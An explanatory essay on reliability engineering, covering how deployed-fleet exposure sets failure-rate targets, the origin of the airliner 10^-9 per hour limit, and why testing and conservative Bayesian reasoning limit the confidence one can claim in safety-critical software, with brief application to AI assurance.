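# How the number of deployed systems and their time in operation set the level of assurance they need

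## How exposure turns a failure rate into a number of failures

Engineers measure a machine's reliability by its failure rate, the number of failures to expect per hour of operation, per mile or per use. You can't tell from the rate alone whether the machine is safe enough to deploy. One failure in ten million hours is a negligible risk to somebody who owns a single vehicle, but a company that runs a hundred thousand of them should expect two or three failures a month. To work out how rare failures must be, people who set safety requirements for airliners, trains and now AI systems therefore need to know how many copies will operate, how long each will run and how much damage a failure does. They also have to decide how sure they need to be that failures are that rare.

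### The basic calculation

Exposure is the total amount of operation in which a failure could occur. For a fleet of N systems that each run h hours a year for T years, it is

E = N × h × T

The right unit of exposure time depends on when the failure can happen. Idaho National Laboratory, a US nuclear research centre, lists reactor-critical-years and site-calendar-hours as separate units. Some failures can happen only while a reactor is running, and others can happen at any hour. Similarly, time a car spends parked doesn't count as exposure for brake failure on the road.

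Multiplying exposure by the failure rate per hour, λ, gives the expected number of failures:

m = λE

The expected number of failures, m, is an average, so if m is 0.3 for one year, ten such fleets would have about three failures in total. If the failure rate stays constant and failures are independent, the number of failures in a single fleet follows the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k failures is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Setting k to zero gives e^(−m), the chance of no failures, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−m).

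A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million operating hours a year. If λ is 10^-7 per hour (one failure in ten million hours), the expected number of failures is 0.3 a year, and the chance of at least one in a year is 26%. With 100,000 vehicles and the same rate, the expected number is 30 a year, or one every twelve days. The last column of the table gives the rate each fleet would need to average one failure per decade.

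| Vehicles | Hours per year | Expected failures per year | Chance of at least one | Rate needed for one failure per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.03% | 3.3 × 10^-5 per hour |
| 1,000 | 3 million | 0.3 | 26% | 3.3 × 10^-8 per hour |
| 10,000 | 30 million | 3 | 95% | 3.3 × 10^-9 per hour |
| 100,000 | 300 million | 30 | practically certain | 3.3 × 10^-10 per hour |

The last column is the acceptable number of failures, m, divided by the exposure, E, so λ = m / E. Someone who prefers to limit the probability p of any failure can use λ = −ln(1 − p) / E instead. For example, limiting the chance of any failure among the 1,000 vehicles in a year to 5% requires a rate of about 1.7 × 10^-8 per hour. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) trace the one-in-a-billion-hours requirement for airliners to this kind of calculation.

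The formula multiplies the number of vehicles by the years each one runs, so 1,000 vehicles running for 100 years have the same exposure as 100,000 vehicles running for one year.

The expected number of failures, m, is easily confused with the probability of at least one failure, because the two are nearly equal when m is small. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns its engineers about this in its *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook*, a guide to judging defects found in airliners already in service. (The current version is a draft that the agency released for comment in 2025, according to MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025), a notice from an aircraft-parts trade association.) Multiplying λ by exposure gives the exact expected count at any size, but only approximates the probability, and the approximation breaks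 down as the product nears 1. At m = 1, the probability of at least one failure is 63%. At m = 30, m can't be read as a probability, because a probability can't exceed 1.

For some systems, failures should be counted per demand rather than per hour. A demand is one occasion on which a system must work correctly, such as a flight, a trip or a request to a chatbot. The same arithmetic applies, with failures per demand multiplied by the number of demands. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, considers an image classifier that handles ten images a second, or 36,000 demands an hour. To fail no more than once in a thousand hours, a rate near the bottom of the aviation scale, it would have to be right 99.999997% of the time.

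### When the rate isn't constant

Parts can fail early because of a manufacturing defect, or late because they wear out. A constant failure rate describes only the period in between, when a part's age doesn't affect its chance of failing. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a fuel pump that wears out. Each pump runs 800 hours a year, and about 30% fail within five years. On the same wear-out curve, only 3% fail in the first year. An engineer who measured that first year and assumed a constant rate would forecast about 15% over five years, half the true figure.

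Conditions of use matter as much as age. ASTM's *A Primer on the Poisson Distribution and Applications in Quality Control* stresses that the interval over which events are counted must be homogeneous, so multiplying a failure rate measured on motorways by hours in city traffic can give the wrong number of failures. For a mixed fleet, the FAA splits the fleet into groups, multiplies rate by exposure for each, and adds the results. This gives the right expected count if the rate in each group is known, but for a new machine in a new setting it often isn't.

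### From failures to harm

Expected harm is the expected number of failures times the average harm per failure. Most failures hurt nobody, so the FAA breaks the harm per failure into the chance that the failure leads to an unsafe outcome such as a crash, the share of occupants typically killed in that outcome, and the number of occupants. Suppose that one in ten of the 30 yearly failures in the large fleet above causes a crash, that each occupant has a one-in-five chance of dying in a crash, and that each vehicle carries two people. The expected toll is 30 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 deaths a year. For a fixed limit on deaths, doubling the harm per failure halves the allowable failure rate, as doubling the fleet would.

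This product doesn't distinguish frequent small accidents from rare disasters. An average of 1.2 deaths a year could come from a crash or two every year, or from one disaster a century that kills 120. The product also needs a common unit of harm, which isn't always available. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, ask how to compare distress among a very large number of chatbot users with pollution and injury from an AI-controlled chemical plant. They leave the comparison as a value judgment, but warn that minor risks can become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale.

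### When the copies share a fault

The discussion so far has treated vehicle failures as independent. In a common-cause failure, one fault or trigger makes several systems fail together, so failures can cluster even if the expected number stays the same.

If 1,000 vehicles each have a 0.03% chance of failing in a given year and fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is roughly one in a trillion. The risk is different if they all run the same software and can fail only through a single trigger, such as a corrupt map update, that stops them all at once. If that trigger has a 0.03% chance of occurring in the year, the expected number of failed vehicles is still 0.0003 × 1,000 = 0.3, so m = λE still holds. However, 1 − e^(−m) no longer gives the chance of at least one failure, because it assumes that failures are independent. That chance falls from 26% to 0.03%,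 but any failure now stops the whole fleet.

The same problem affects backups. NIST says that one may multiply the reliabilities of components only when they are independent. Two independent computers that each fail once in a thousand trips will both fail on about one trip in a million. If the same bug causes every failure in both, the pair fails once in a thousand trips, as often as one computer alone. Having separate teams build the two computers helps, but Bloomfield and Rushby caution that it is very difficult to measure how much, and that engineers cannot just assume the failures are independent.

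A shared fault doesn't always produce simultaneous failures. If every aircraft of a type has the same design error, but the error only matters when a particular sensor breaks, then accidents will happen one at a time, as individual sensors break. The FAA uses the frequency of the triggering event as the rate in such cases, since the error itself is always present. Whether a shared fault causes simultaneous failures depends on whether its trigger affects one machine or many at once.

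Lohn observes that the diversity of human operators provides some assurance against the same failure occurring across an entire fleet. Identical copies of software lack this protection, but a developer can test the software in depth before copying it, whereas testing every driver or pilot in depth is impractical.

### Individual risk and fleet risk

Individual risk is the chance that a particular user comes to harm in a given trip, hour or year. Fleet risk is the expected number of harmful events across all deployed systems over a stated period. If the failure rate stays the same, adding vehicles raises fleet risk but not individual risk. For example, expanding a fleet from 1,000 to 100,000 vehicles increases fleet risk a hundredfold, while each passenger remains as safe as before.

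The FAA calculates both individual risk and fleet risk when it decides whether a defect in an airliner type is a safety issue. Only the formula for fleet risk includes the number of aircraft and their hours. For larger airliners, the fleet risk guideline for an uncorrected defect is 3 expected deaths over the remaining life of the fleet. The individual risk guideline is a 10^-7 chance of fatal injury per flight hour. These guidelines do not compel action by themselves, and the FAA's *Risk Assessment Methodology for Transport Category Airplanes*, the draft policy statement that accompanies the handbook, describes the method as one of several factors in a safety decision.

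A regulator would want both guidelines, because looking only at individual risk would let a large fleet go on having accidents as long as the risk to each passenger was small enough to reasonably ignore. If aircraft carrying 150 people have a defect exactly at the individual guideline, the expected toll reaches 3 deaths after 200,000 flight hours. About seven aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would accumulate those hours in a decade. Nearly every airliner type flies far more than that, so the fleet guideline is stricter for a defect that affects all flights equally.

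The individual guideline matters where exposure is small. A few aircraft close to retirement might have a dangerous defect and still produce a low expected toll because they have so little flying left. The same is true of a small subset of flights that is much riskier than the rest, such as those with a latent failure on board (one that has happened but that nobody has noticed). A fleet average would hide the danger, and people on those flights would face a risk that the regulator would not accept for anybody else. The FAA therefore has its engineers calculate individual risk for the riskier flights when at least ten such flights are likely to occur. It tolerates more risk while a repair programme is under way, but treats 10^-5 per flight hour as the level above which airliners should not carry paying passengers for any period.

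### Target, confidence and rigour

Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance as the process of justifying a claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, cause certain harms. This process usually produces an assurance case, a structured argument in which evidence such as tests, analyses and operating records supports smaller claims, which in turn support a main claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. In critical industries, a regulator reads the assurance case before deciding whether to let the system operate.

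Target, confidence and rigour get confused in discussions of how good an assurance case has to be. The target is the failure rate the system must achieve, for instance less than 10^-9 per hour. Confidence is the probability an assessor gives to the claim that the system meets the target. An assessor who is 95% confident expects to be wrong about one such claim in twenty, and when the target is very small, that remaining doubt can matter more than the target. Rigour is how demanding the methods used to gain that confidence were, including how thorough the reviews were, how independent the checkers were, and whether anyone proved properties of the software mathematically or only tested it.

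The same evidence supports different rates at different levels of confidence. Suppose a fleet has run 3 million hours without a failure and there is no other evidence. The FAA suggests estimating the rate as 0.693 divided by the hours, which gives 2.3 × 10^-7 per hour. This is a 50% confidence estimate, as likely to be too low as too high. At 95% confidence, the lowest rate the record supports is about 10^-6 per hour, roughly four times higher. A decision-maker therefore needs to know the confidence level to interpret either rate. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found no explicit guidance in the earlier FAA handbook on how uncertainty in the calculated risks should affect decisions. The current draft of the handbook has engineers record a statement of confidence, in words, beside each risk value.

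Development rigour is what people most often mistake for a failure rate. Industry standards sort software into levels by how much harm its failure could do, and higher levels require more demanding development work. Lohn matches these levels to approximate hourly failure rates, with 10^-9 for the top level in aviation and 10^-8 for the top level in cars. He concedes that reading the levels as tolerable failure rates misrepresents the standards. DO-178C, the aviation software standard, states that engineers cannot quantify the likelihood of a software error the way they can for random hardware failures. A team that completes every task required for the top aviation level has good reason to believe its software is very reliable, but it hasn't measured a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

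Bloomfield and Rushby argue that critical systems need different methods of development and justification from those used for everyday reliability, and that applying the everyday methods with more effort isn't enough. Their 2024 report sketches a scale of assurance from weak (about 10^-3 failures per hour) through modest (10^-6) and strong (10^-9) to exceptional (10^-12), which existential risks from AI might require. They call these allocations speculative because the right values would depend on how many systems people deploy, how they use them and what harm the systems could do.

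## Airliners: where the one-in-a-billion requirement comes from

Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of airliner, its manufacturer must show that dangerous failures in systems such as the flight controls and electrical power are rare enough. The American and European rules on this, both numbered 25.1309, apply to failure conditions. A failure condition is an effect on the aircraft or on people, such as loss of control, together with the failures or errors that cause it. A condition that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft, counts as catastrophic, and the rules require it to be "extremely improbable".

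The FAA's advisory circular *System Design and Analysis* (AC 25.1309-1B, 2024) defines an extremely improbable condition as one "not anticipated to occur during the total operational life" of all aircraft of a given type. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a compilation of rules and guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, has nearly the same wording under AMC 25.1309. Both regulators put this at an average probability on the order of 10^-9 or less per flight hour. The FAA counts values within a factor of three as "on the order of".

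The average is the number of times engineers predict the condition will occur over the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the hours those aircraft will fly. Multiplying the average by those hours therefore gives the expected number of occurrences, m.

### Worse consequences, lower limits

The catastrophic limit is the strictest of four limits. The table shows how the permitted probability falls as the consequences get worse. The last two columns give the expected number of occurrences for a condition exactly at its limit, for one aircraft that flies 100,000 hours and for a fleet of 1,000 such aircraft.

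| Severity | Typical effect | Required to be | Limit per flight hour | One aircraft's life | Fleet's life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable or rarer | 10^-3 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10^-5 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may be unable to cope, a few serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | 10^-7 | 0.01 | 10 |
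| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable | 10^-9 | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

Each step up in severity divides the permitted rate by 100. A failure with no effect on safety, such as a dead entertainment screen, has no limit. EASA wants it to be extremely remote that the display showing pilots whether the aircraft is level gives a dangerously wrong reading without a warning. It generally treats an error of more than 5 degrees in pitch or 10 degrees in roll as dangerous.

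More severe failure conditions also require more analysis. Manufacturers don't have to calculate a probability for minor conditions, but hazardous and catastrophic ones normally need a detailed safety analysis.

The top category covers everything from two deaths to several hundred, so a small regional jet and the largest airliner have the same limit. *Normalized Average Probability*, an essay on the mathematics website MathPages, offers a justification based on deaths per passenger-mile. An aircraft with twice as many passengers loses twice as many people in a crash, but it also provides twice as many passenger-miles, so the risk per passenger-mile is the same. A limit of this kind doesn't restrict the number of deaths in one accident, but the FAA's guideline of 3 expected deaths for defects found in service takes that number into account.

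### The derivation from accident rates

The figure of 10^-9 goes back to the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Serious accidents were happening about once per million flight hours, a rate of 10^-6 per hour.
2. About a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's own systems, which gives 10^-7 per hour.
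3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together should happen at most once in ten million hours.
4. If an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and each gets an equal share, the limit for each is 10^-7 / 100 = 10^-9 per hour.

According to the FAA, the Concorde standard stopped at the third step, limiting the total but giving no figure for individual catastrophic conditions. Engineers couldn't tell whether an aircraft met the limit until they had analysed all of its systems together. The British authority found this onerous, so it added the division by 100 to its general airworthiness requirements. Engineers could then check each condition against a fixed number without first analysing the rest of the aircraft. The FAA adopted essentially the same values in 1982 and hasn't changed them since.

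The FAA describes the one-tenth share as a rough estimate, and EASA says the figure of 100 conditions was assumed "arbitrarily". None of the four steps uses the number of aircraft. They limit accidents per hour of flying, so the limit would be the same for a type with ten aircraft or ten thousand.

### The derivation from the life of a fleet

Bloomfield and Rushby derive 10^-9 differently, starting from the requirement that a catastrophic condition should not occur in the life of the type. They put that life at 10^8 to 10^9 flights for modern airliners, with an average flight of about 90 minutes. The total exposure is then 1.5 × 10^8 to 1.5 × 10^9 hours. To expect no more than one occurrence in that time, the rate must be at most the reciprocal of the exposure, which is 6.7 × 10^-9 per hour for the smaller figure and 6.7 × 10^-10 for the larger. They round this to about 10^-9.

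However, expecting one occurrence is different from not anticipating any. At exactly 10^-9 per hour, the chance that the condition occurs at least once is 14% over the shorter fleet life and 78% over the longer one. Keeping that chance to 5% over the longer life would require a rate of about 3.4 × 10^-11 per hour. Few types are likely to fly 1.5 billion hours, which would take 10,000 aircraft 50 years at 3,000 hours a year each. The rounded figure of 10^-9 fits the wording reasonably well for a type whose fleet life is near the lower end of the range.

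Converting a probability per flight to one per hour can also hide risk. MathPages describes a system that is dangerous only in the first half hour of a flight, with a 10^-8 chance of catastrophe per flight. On ten-hour flights this averages 10^-9 per hour, which just meets the limit. On two-hour flights the same system averages 5 × 10^-9 and fails, because the aircraft takes off five times as often for the same number of hours. The FAA no longer allows this averaging for hazards confined to one phase of flight. It has engineers divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so this system would fail at 10^-8 on flights of either length.

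### Whether the derivations agree

Both derivations produce 10^-9, but the accident-rate derivation limits the combined rate of all catastrophic conditions, while the fleet-life derivation limits the rate of each condition separately. For example, if an aircraft type flies a billion hours and has 100 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, the combined rate is 100 × 10^-9 = 10^-7 per hour, and the expected number of catastrophes in the life of the type is 100.

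This result is consistent with the accident-rate derivation, which allowed one catastrophe per ten million hours, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition of extremely improbable. Each condition would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once, so about 63 of the 100 conditions would occur, even though the definition covers only conditions that are not anticipated to occur. Reducing the expected total number of occurrences to one would require a limit of 10^-11 for each condition.

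The derivations agree for a fleet that flies ten million hours, because 100 × 10^-9 × 10^7 = 1. About 110 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach that total in 30 years. MathPages uses the same ten million hours to explain the original intent that any one system failure should have less than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe in that time.

In *Systematic Safety* (1982), published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, Lloyd and Tye wrote that catastrophic system failures "should virtually never occur in the whole fleet life", and allowed for as many as 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions. An engineer quotes the passage in *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list. A limit of 10^-9 per flight hour for each condition nearly meets this goal for a fleet that flies about ten million hours in total. It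 doesn't for a fleet that flies a hundred times as long, unless the real conditions are fewer or much rarer than the calculation assumes.

### Why the real number should be far below 100

The figure of 100 catastrophic conditions is arbitrary and may be wrong. The International Federation of Airworthiness repeats it as an assumption about a typical large aircraft, but another participant in the mailing-list discussion remembered it as about 10. With 10 conditions, each at the limit, the expected number of catastrophes in a billion hours falls to 10. The count could also exceed 100, particularly in an aircraft whose systems interact in many ways, so the figure gives little assurance by itself.

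A better reason to expect fewer catastrophes is that most conditions should be far rarer than the limit. This follows largely from a separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is. The FAA tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight. A design that depended entirely on one part wouldn't normally be acceptable, even if the part's calculated failure rate were 10^-12 per hour. The rule has an exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, but manufacturers may not use probability calculations to argue for it.

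The rule also treats failures as a single failure if engineers can't show that they are independent. For example, two hydraulic pumps that depend on the same power supply don't count as a pump and a backup. This protects against mistakes in the probability calculations, which matters because component data are often imprecise and no feasible amount of testing could confirm a rate as low as 10^-9.

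A catastrophic condition therefore normally needs at least two independent failures, and each additional failure required makes it much less likely. If every component has a 10^-5 chance of failing during a one-hour flight, two particular components will both fail on one flight in 10^10, and three on one in 10^15. A design that needs one more backup to get below 10^-9 may end up far below it. Suppose that 5 of the 100 conditions are at the limit and the other 95 are a hundred times rarer. The expected number of catastrophes in a billion hours is then about 6, and 5 of them come from the conditions at the limit.

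These calculations assume that the backups work. A latent failure, which nobody has noticed, can leave an aircraft one further failure away from a catastrophe. If two failures would be enough to cause a catastrophe and one could stay hidden for more than a flight, the regulators allow at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the latent failure is present. The pair then meets the 10^-9 limit only if the other failure occurs no more than about 10^-6 times per hour.

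Some dangerous faults will get past all of this, but they needn't remain for the life of the fleet. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that airlines and manufacturers report incidents, investigators look for the causes, and the FAA orders corrections or occasionally grounds a fleet. If an overlooked design fault caused a crash every 100 million hours, a billion hours of flying would produce about ten crashes. Fixing it after the first crash, or after a less serious incident, would prevent most of them. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying before the repairs and some repairs are imperfect. The correction can still come late, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX, which regulators grounded only after two crashes.

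The FAA says that its probability limits aren't accident-rate goals or expectations. It doesn't accept a calculated probability of 10^-9 as sufficient if experience shows that the failure can occur.

### Larger fleets

The limit has stayed at 10^-9 while air traffic has grown. *Difference between software reliability and astrology* includes one contributor's rough figures for how often failures at each level would occur worldwide. These figures imply 250,000 to 375,000 flight hours a day. With that much traffic, a single failure condition at 10^-9 per flight hour on every aircraft would cause a catastrophe about once a decade. If every aircraft type were at the original overall limit of 10^-7, there would be 9 to 14 catastrophic system failures a year. The actual rate is presumably well below that, because the FAA considers the safety achieved in service acceptable.

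Under a fixed limit per hour, this growth raises fleet risk but not individual risk. Lundberg (1962), in a paper on supersonic airliners, argued that flying was already safe enough that individual passengers had little reason to worry. He thought the number of accidents a year mattered more because it affected public confidence.

Assessing each aircraft type separately also leaves out part of the fleet's risk. The FAA says its objective is that a catastrophic condition should not occur on any airliner covered by the rule, but in practice it judges one application at a time. Suppose that ten types each fly 100 million hours, and each has one catastrophic condition with a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour. The chance of a catastrophe is about 10% for each type and about 63% across all ten.

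For a very large fleet, the written definition is stricter than the numerical limit. A manufacturer has to show that the condition isn't anticipated in the life of all aircraft of the type, and a rate of 10^-9 per flight hour doesn't show that for a type expected to fly 1.5 billion hours. The FAA treats the numerical limit as only part of the evidence, so it has grounds to ask for more. But the limit is the same however many aircraft the manufacturer expects to sell.

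The same issue could arise with new kinds of aircraft if operators fly them for many more hours than a typical airliner type. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, EASA plans to apply the 10^-9 limit to electric air taxis that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

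## Airliners: why testing cannot show the target, and what supplies the confidence

A manufacturer has to convince the regulator that a new type of airliner is safe before it carries passengers, when it has flown only its test programme. For parts that break or wear out, engineers can calculate a failure rate from the record of similar parts in older aircraft. Software doesn't wear out, but it can contain design mistakes, which are present in every copy from the first day and cause a failure when some combination of inputs triggers them. New software has no record of its own, and the obvious way to get one is to run it for a long time and see whether it fails.

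### What failure-free running can show

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much an observer could learn this way. Suppose that a program has run for t0 hours without failing. Its failure rate λ is constant but unknown, and the observer starts with no idea what it is, treating every value as equally plausible. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives each value of λ a weight of t0 × e^(−λt0). Averaging the chance of surviving t more hours, e^(−λt), over those weights gives

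R(t) = t0 / (t0 + t)

If t equals t0, the probability is one half, so a program that has run for n hours without failing has an even chance of running for another n. After 1,000 failure-free hours, its chance of lasting a further million is about 0.1%. We would have to observe a billion failure-free hours before the program had an even chance of completing another billion without failing.

A billion hours of testing on a single system would take about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that 1,000 copies tested together would still need more than a century. Even a billion hours would give only modest confidence, because an assessor needs three billion to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 10^-9 per hour.

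Butler and Finelli (1993), working at NASA, reached the same conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait to see one failure. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 10^-9, the average wait when testing one copy of the system is 10^10 hours, or 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but they thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem, measured in miles instead of hours.

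The software may still be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a team might achieve 10^-9 and not know it until the product had been in service for a very long time.

### Attempts to shorten the test

Developers repair software when it fails, and Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from the resulting improvement. They used data from an earlier experiment in which researchers removed bugs from several programs one at a time. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. A flight computer that handles ten inputs a second needs that chance to be about 3 × 10^-15. If the trend held, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take some 340,000 years.

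Repairs bring diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and the only way to check for one is to run the system longer.

A second idea is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the majority's output. Consider three versions that run once a second and each fail on one input in a million. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the versions fail independently, the combined system fails about once in a hundred million hours. Without independence, the chance of failure in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1%. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases and found that versions failed together far more often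 than independence would predict.

Further testing can't establish that very reliable programs fail independently. If three versions each fail at a rate of 10^-5 per hour and joint failures occur at 10^-7 per hour, a century of testing would probably reveal no joint failure. A tester who took this as proof of independence would report a system failure rate of about 3 × 10^-10 per hour, more than 300 times too low.

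Simulation has changed the calculation more than either of these. About 115,000 simulated flight computers running at normal speed would accumulate a billion hours in a year. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible. But they argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. Bloomfield and Rushby add that testers must draw the cases at random from the situations the software will meet in service, in the right proportions. For a target of 10^-9, those include situations so rare that nobody may have recorded one.

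### How doubt limits a claim

It's possible to put a number on doubts like these. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, start from the premise that experts can rarely be certain of a claim about safety. Suppose that an assessor has confidence 1 − x that a system's probability of failure per demand is at most p. There is then a probability x that the claim is false, and the assessor has said nothing about how bad the system would be in that case. The cautious assumption is that it would fail every time. The estimated chance of failure on the next demand is then

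(1 − x) × p + x × 1 = x + p − xp

With 95% confidence, x is 0.05. If p is 10^-4, the estimate is 0.0501, and if p is 10^-9, it is 0.0500. Making the claimed probability 100,000 times smaller hardly changes the estimate, because nearly all the risk comes from the chance that the claim is wrong.

To bring the cautious estimate down to 10^-9, both p and x must be below 10^-9, so the assessor would have to expect to be wrong about fewer than one such claim in a billion. It is hard to see how anyone could justify that much confidence in their own judgment. Each time the target becomes ten times stricter, the allowed doubt and the allowed failure rate both shrink by a factor of ten.

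The assumption that a wrong claim means failure on every demand is harsh, since an aircraft that has completed several hundred test flights doesn't crash on every flight. If the assessor could be sure that the system fails on no more than a fraction q of demands even when the claim is wrong, the estimate would fall to xq + (1 − x)p. But with x at 0.05, q would still have to be below about 2 × 10^-8 to meet the 10^-9 target, and testing can't establish that either. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a method called the "chain of confidence", in which the assessor models how wrong the claim might be and then examines that answer in the same way.

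### Confidence that there are no faults

A short test can't supply the missing confidence, so most of it has to come from somewhere else. Littlewood and Strigini consider a system that must have a 50% chance of running a million hours without failure, and that has passed a 1,000-hour test with no failures. In one of their examples, an observer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test to reach 50% after it.

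Software allows a kind of belief that would make no sense for a tyre or a pump, namely that it contains no dangerous fault at all. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, build a theory of certification on it. Let P be the probability that the software has no fault capable of causing a catastrophe. If it does have one, let q be the chance that the fault causes a catastrophe on any given flight. The chance of surviving n flights is

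P + (1 − P) × (1 − q)^n

The second term shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate, but the first doesn't depend on n. If P is 99%, the chance of no software catastrophe is at least 99% however many aircraft the manufacturer sells and however long they fly. With a fixed failure rate, that chance keeps falling as the fleet flies more. The confidence needed is also easier to grasp, since an assessor can at least imagine being right 99 times in 100.

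Regulators still need to know what happens if the software does have a fault, which might cause a crash in the first month. Failure-free flights are useful evidence, but a standard Bayesian calculation would also need a full prior distribution, which states how likely every possible value of q was before the flights. Assessors rarely have grounds for one, and choosing one for convenience can make the result unjustifiably optimistic.

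Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence can justify, for example 90% confidence that the software has no faults. The calculation then covers every prior distribution that fits this statement, and the assessor reports the most pessimistic result. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) traces the idea to the 2011 paper by Bishop and colleagues.

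With P at 90%, the chance that the next n flights are free of failure, given that the first r were, is

(0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^(r+n)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − q)^r)

The denominator is the chance of getting through the first r flights, and the numerator is the chance of getting through all r + n. The least favourable prior puts all of the remaining 10% on the single value of q that makes the fraction smallest. That value is neither very large nor very small, because a fault that occurs often would probably have appeared already, and one that almost never occurs would probably not appear in the next n flights either.

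Suppose that an aircraft has made 1,000 test flights and the question is whether it will survive the next 10,000. The worst case is a fault that destroys about one flight in 4,000. Such a fault would have a 78% chance of staying hidden through the tests but only an 8% chance through the next 10,000 flights. If the probability that it exists was 10% before the tests, passing them reduces that to 8%. The chance of no catastrophe is therefore about 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.08, or 93%.

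The table compares this with what the same flights would show if the assessor knew nothing else.

| Further flights | Chance of no failure, no other evidence | Worst case, 90% confident of no faults |
|---|---|---|
| As many as already flown | 50% | 97% |
| 10 times as many | 9% | 93% |
| 100 times as many | 1% | 90.5% |
| Without limit | Falls towards 0 | Never below 90% |

With 95% prior confidence, the figure for ten times as many flights rises to 96%. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore state that, given such confidence, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely.

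A 90% floor is not very reassuring over the life of an airliner type, though. If each type had a 10% chance of containing a fault that would eventually cause a catastrophe, one type in ten would have such an accident. Flight tests barely raise that floor, because they cover about 1,000 flights, by Rushby and colleagues' figure, a tiny fraction of what a type flies in its life. Rushby and colleagues suggest 99%, or whatever figure matches "not expected to occur", and note that a regulator could begin by seeking confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft then in service.

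The calculation also assumes that flights are independent and that the future resembles the past. Salako and Zhao give reasons to doubt independence, such as bad weather that puts flight controls under growing stress, and show that ignoring dependence between flights can make a claim too optimistic. A software update also weakens the argument, because the earlier flights ran a different program.

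### What aviation regulators accept

The mathematics doesn't provide a way to reach 90% or 99% confidence. In aviation, regulators rely on how the manufacturer developed and checked the software. Under DO-178C, the worst failure condition that software could contribute to determines its level, and the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet. The table lists the number of objectives, as counted by Rushby and colleagues, and the probability limits for the same severities. DO-178C doesn't claim to guarantee those limits.

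| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Limit for that severity, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 10^-9 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 10^-7 |
| C | Major | 62 | 10^-5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 10^-3 |

Much of the work is examining requirements, specifications and code, and tracing each to the next. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods as elementary and say they are mostly code reviews, testing and static analysis (checking the code without running it), with very little mathematical proof. Assessors don't expect to find faults at this stage. According to Rushby and colleagues, finding any would cast serious doubt on the development process.

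Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but its limit on failures is 100 times stricter. Level A also requires people independent of the developers to do more of the checking, so the count understates the extra work. Even so, nobody could derive a hundredfold reduction in failures from the list of objectives.

The committee behind the standard had tried to set numerical limits on software errors but found no method it could trust enough for certification, according to earlier editions quoted by Littlewood and Strigini. *Design for Validation*, a paper on building systems that engineers can rigorously check, quotes a senior official of the British Civil Aviation Authority conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from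 past safe operation*, Western aviation regulators still do not ask for a statistical argument about design faults and accept compliance with DO-178C as sufficient.

Britain's nuclear regulator goes further and asks for independent checks, including statistical testing, as well as evidence of good development. It can do so because no single protection system has to provide all of a plant's safety. Under draft guidance from 1991, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, so a plant that needed greater reliability had to add separate safeguards. About 30,000 test demands without a failure would support that figure at 95% confidence, and running that many is feasible. Flight controls are harder to treat this way, because an aircraft in the air can't shut down and wait for repairs as a reactor can.

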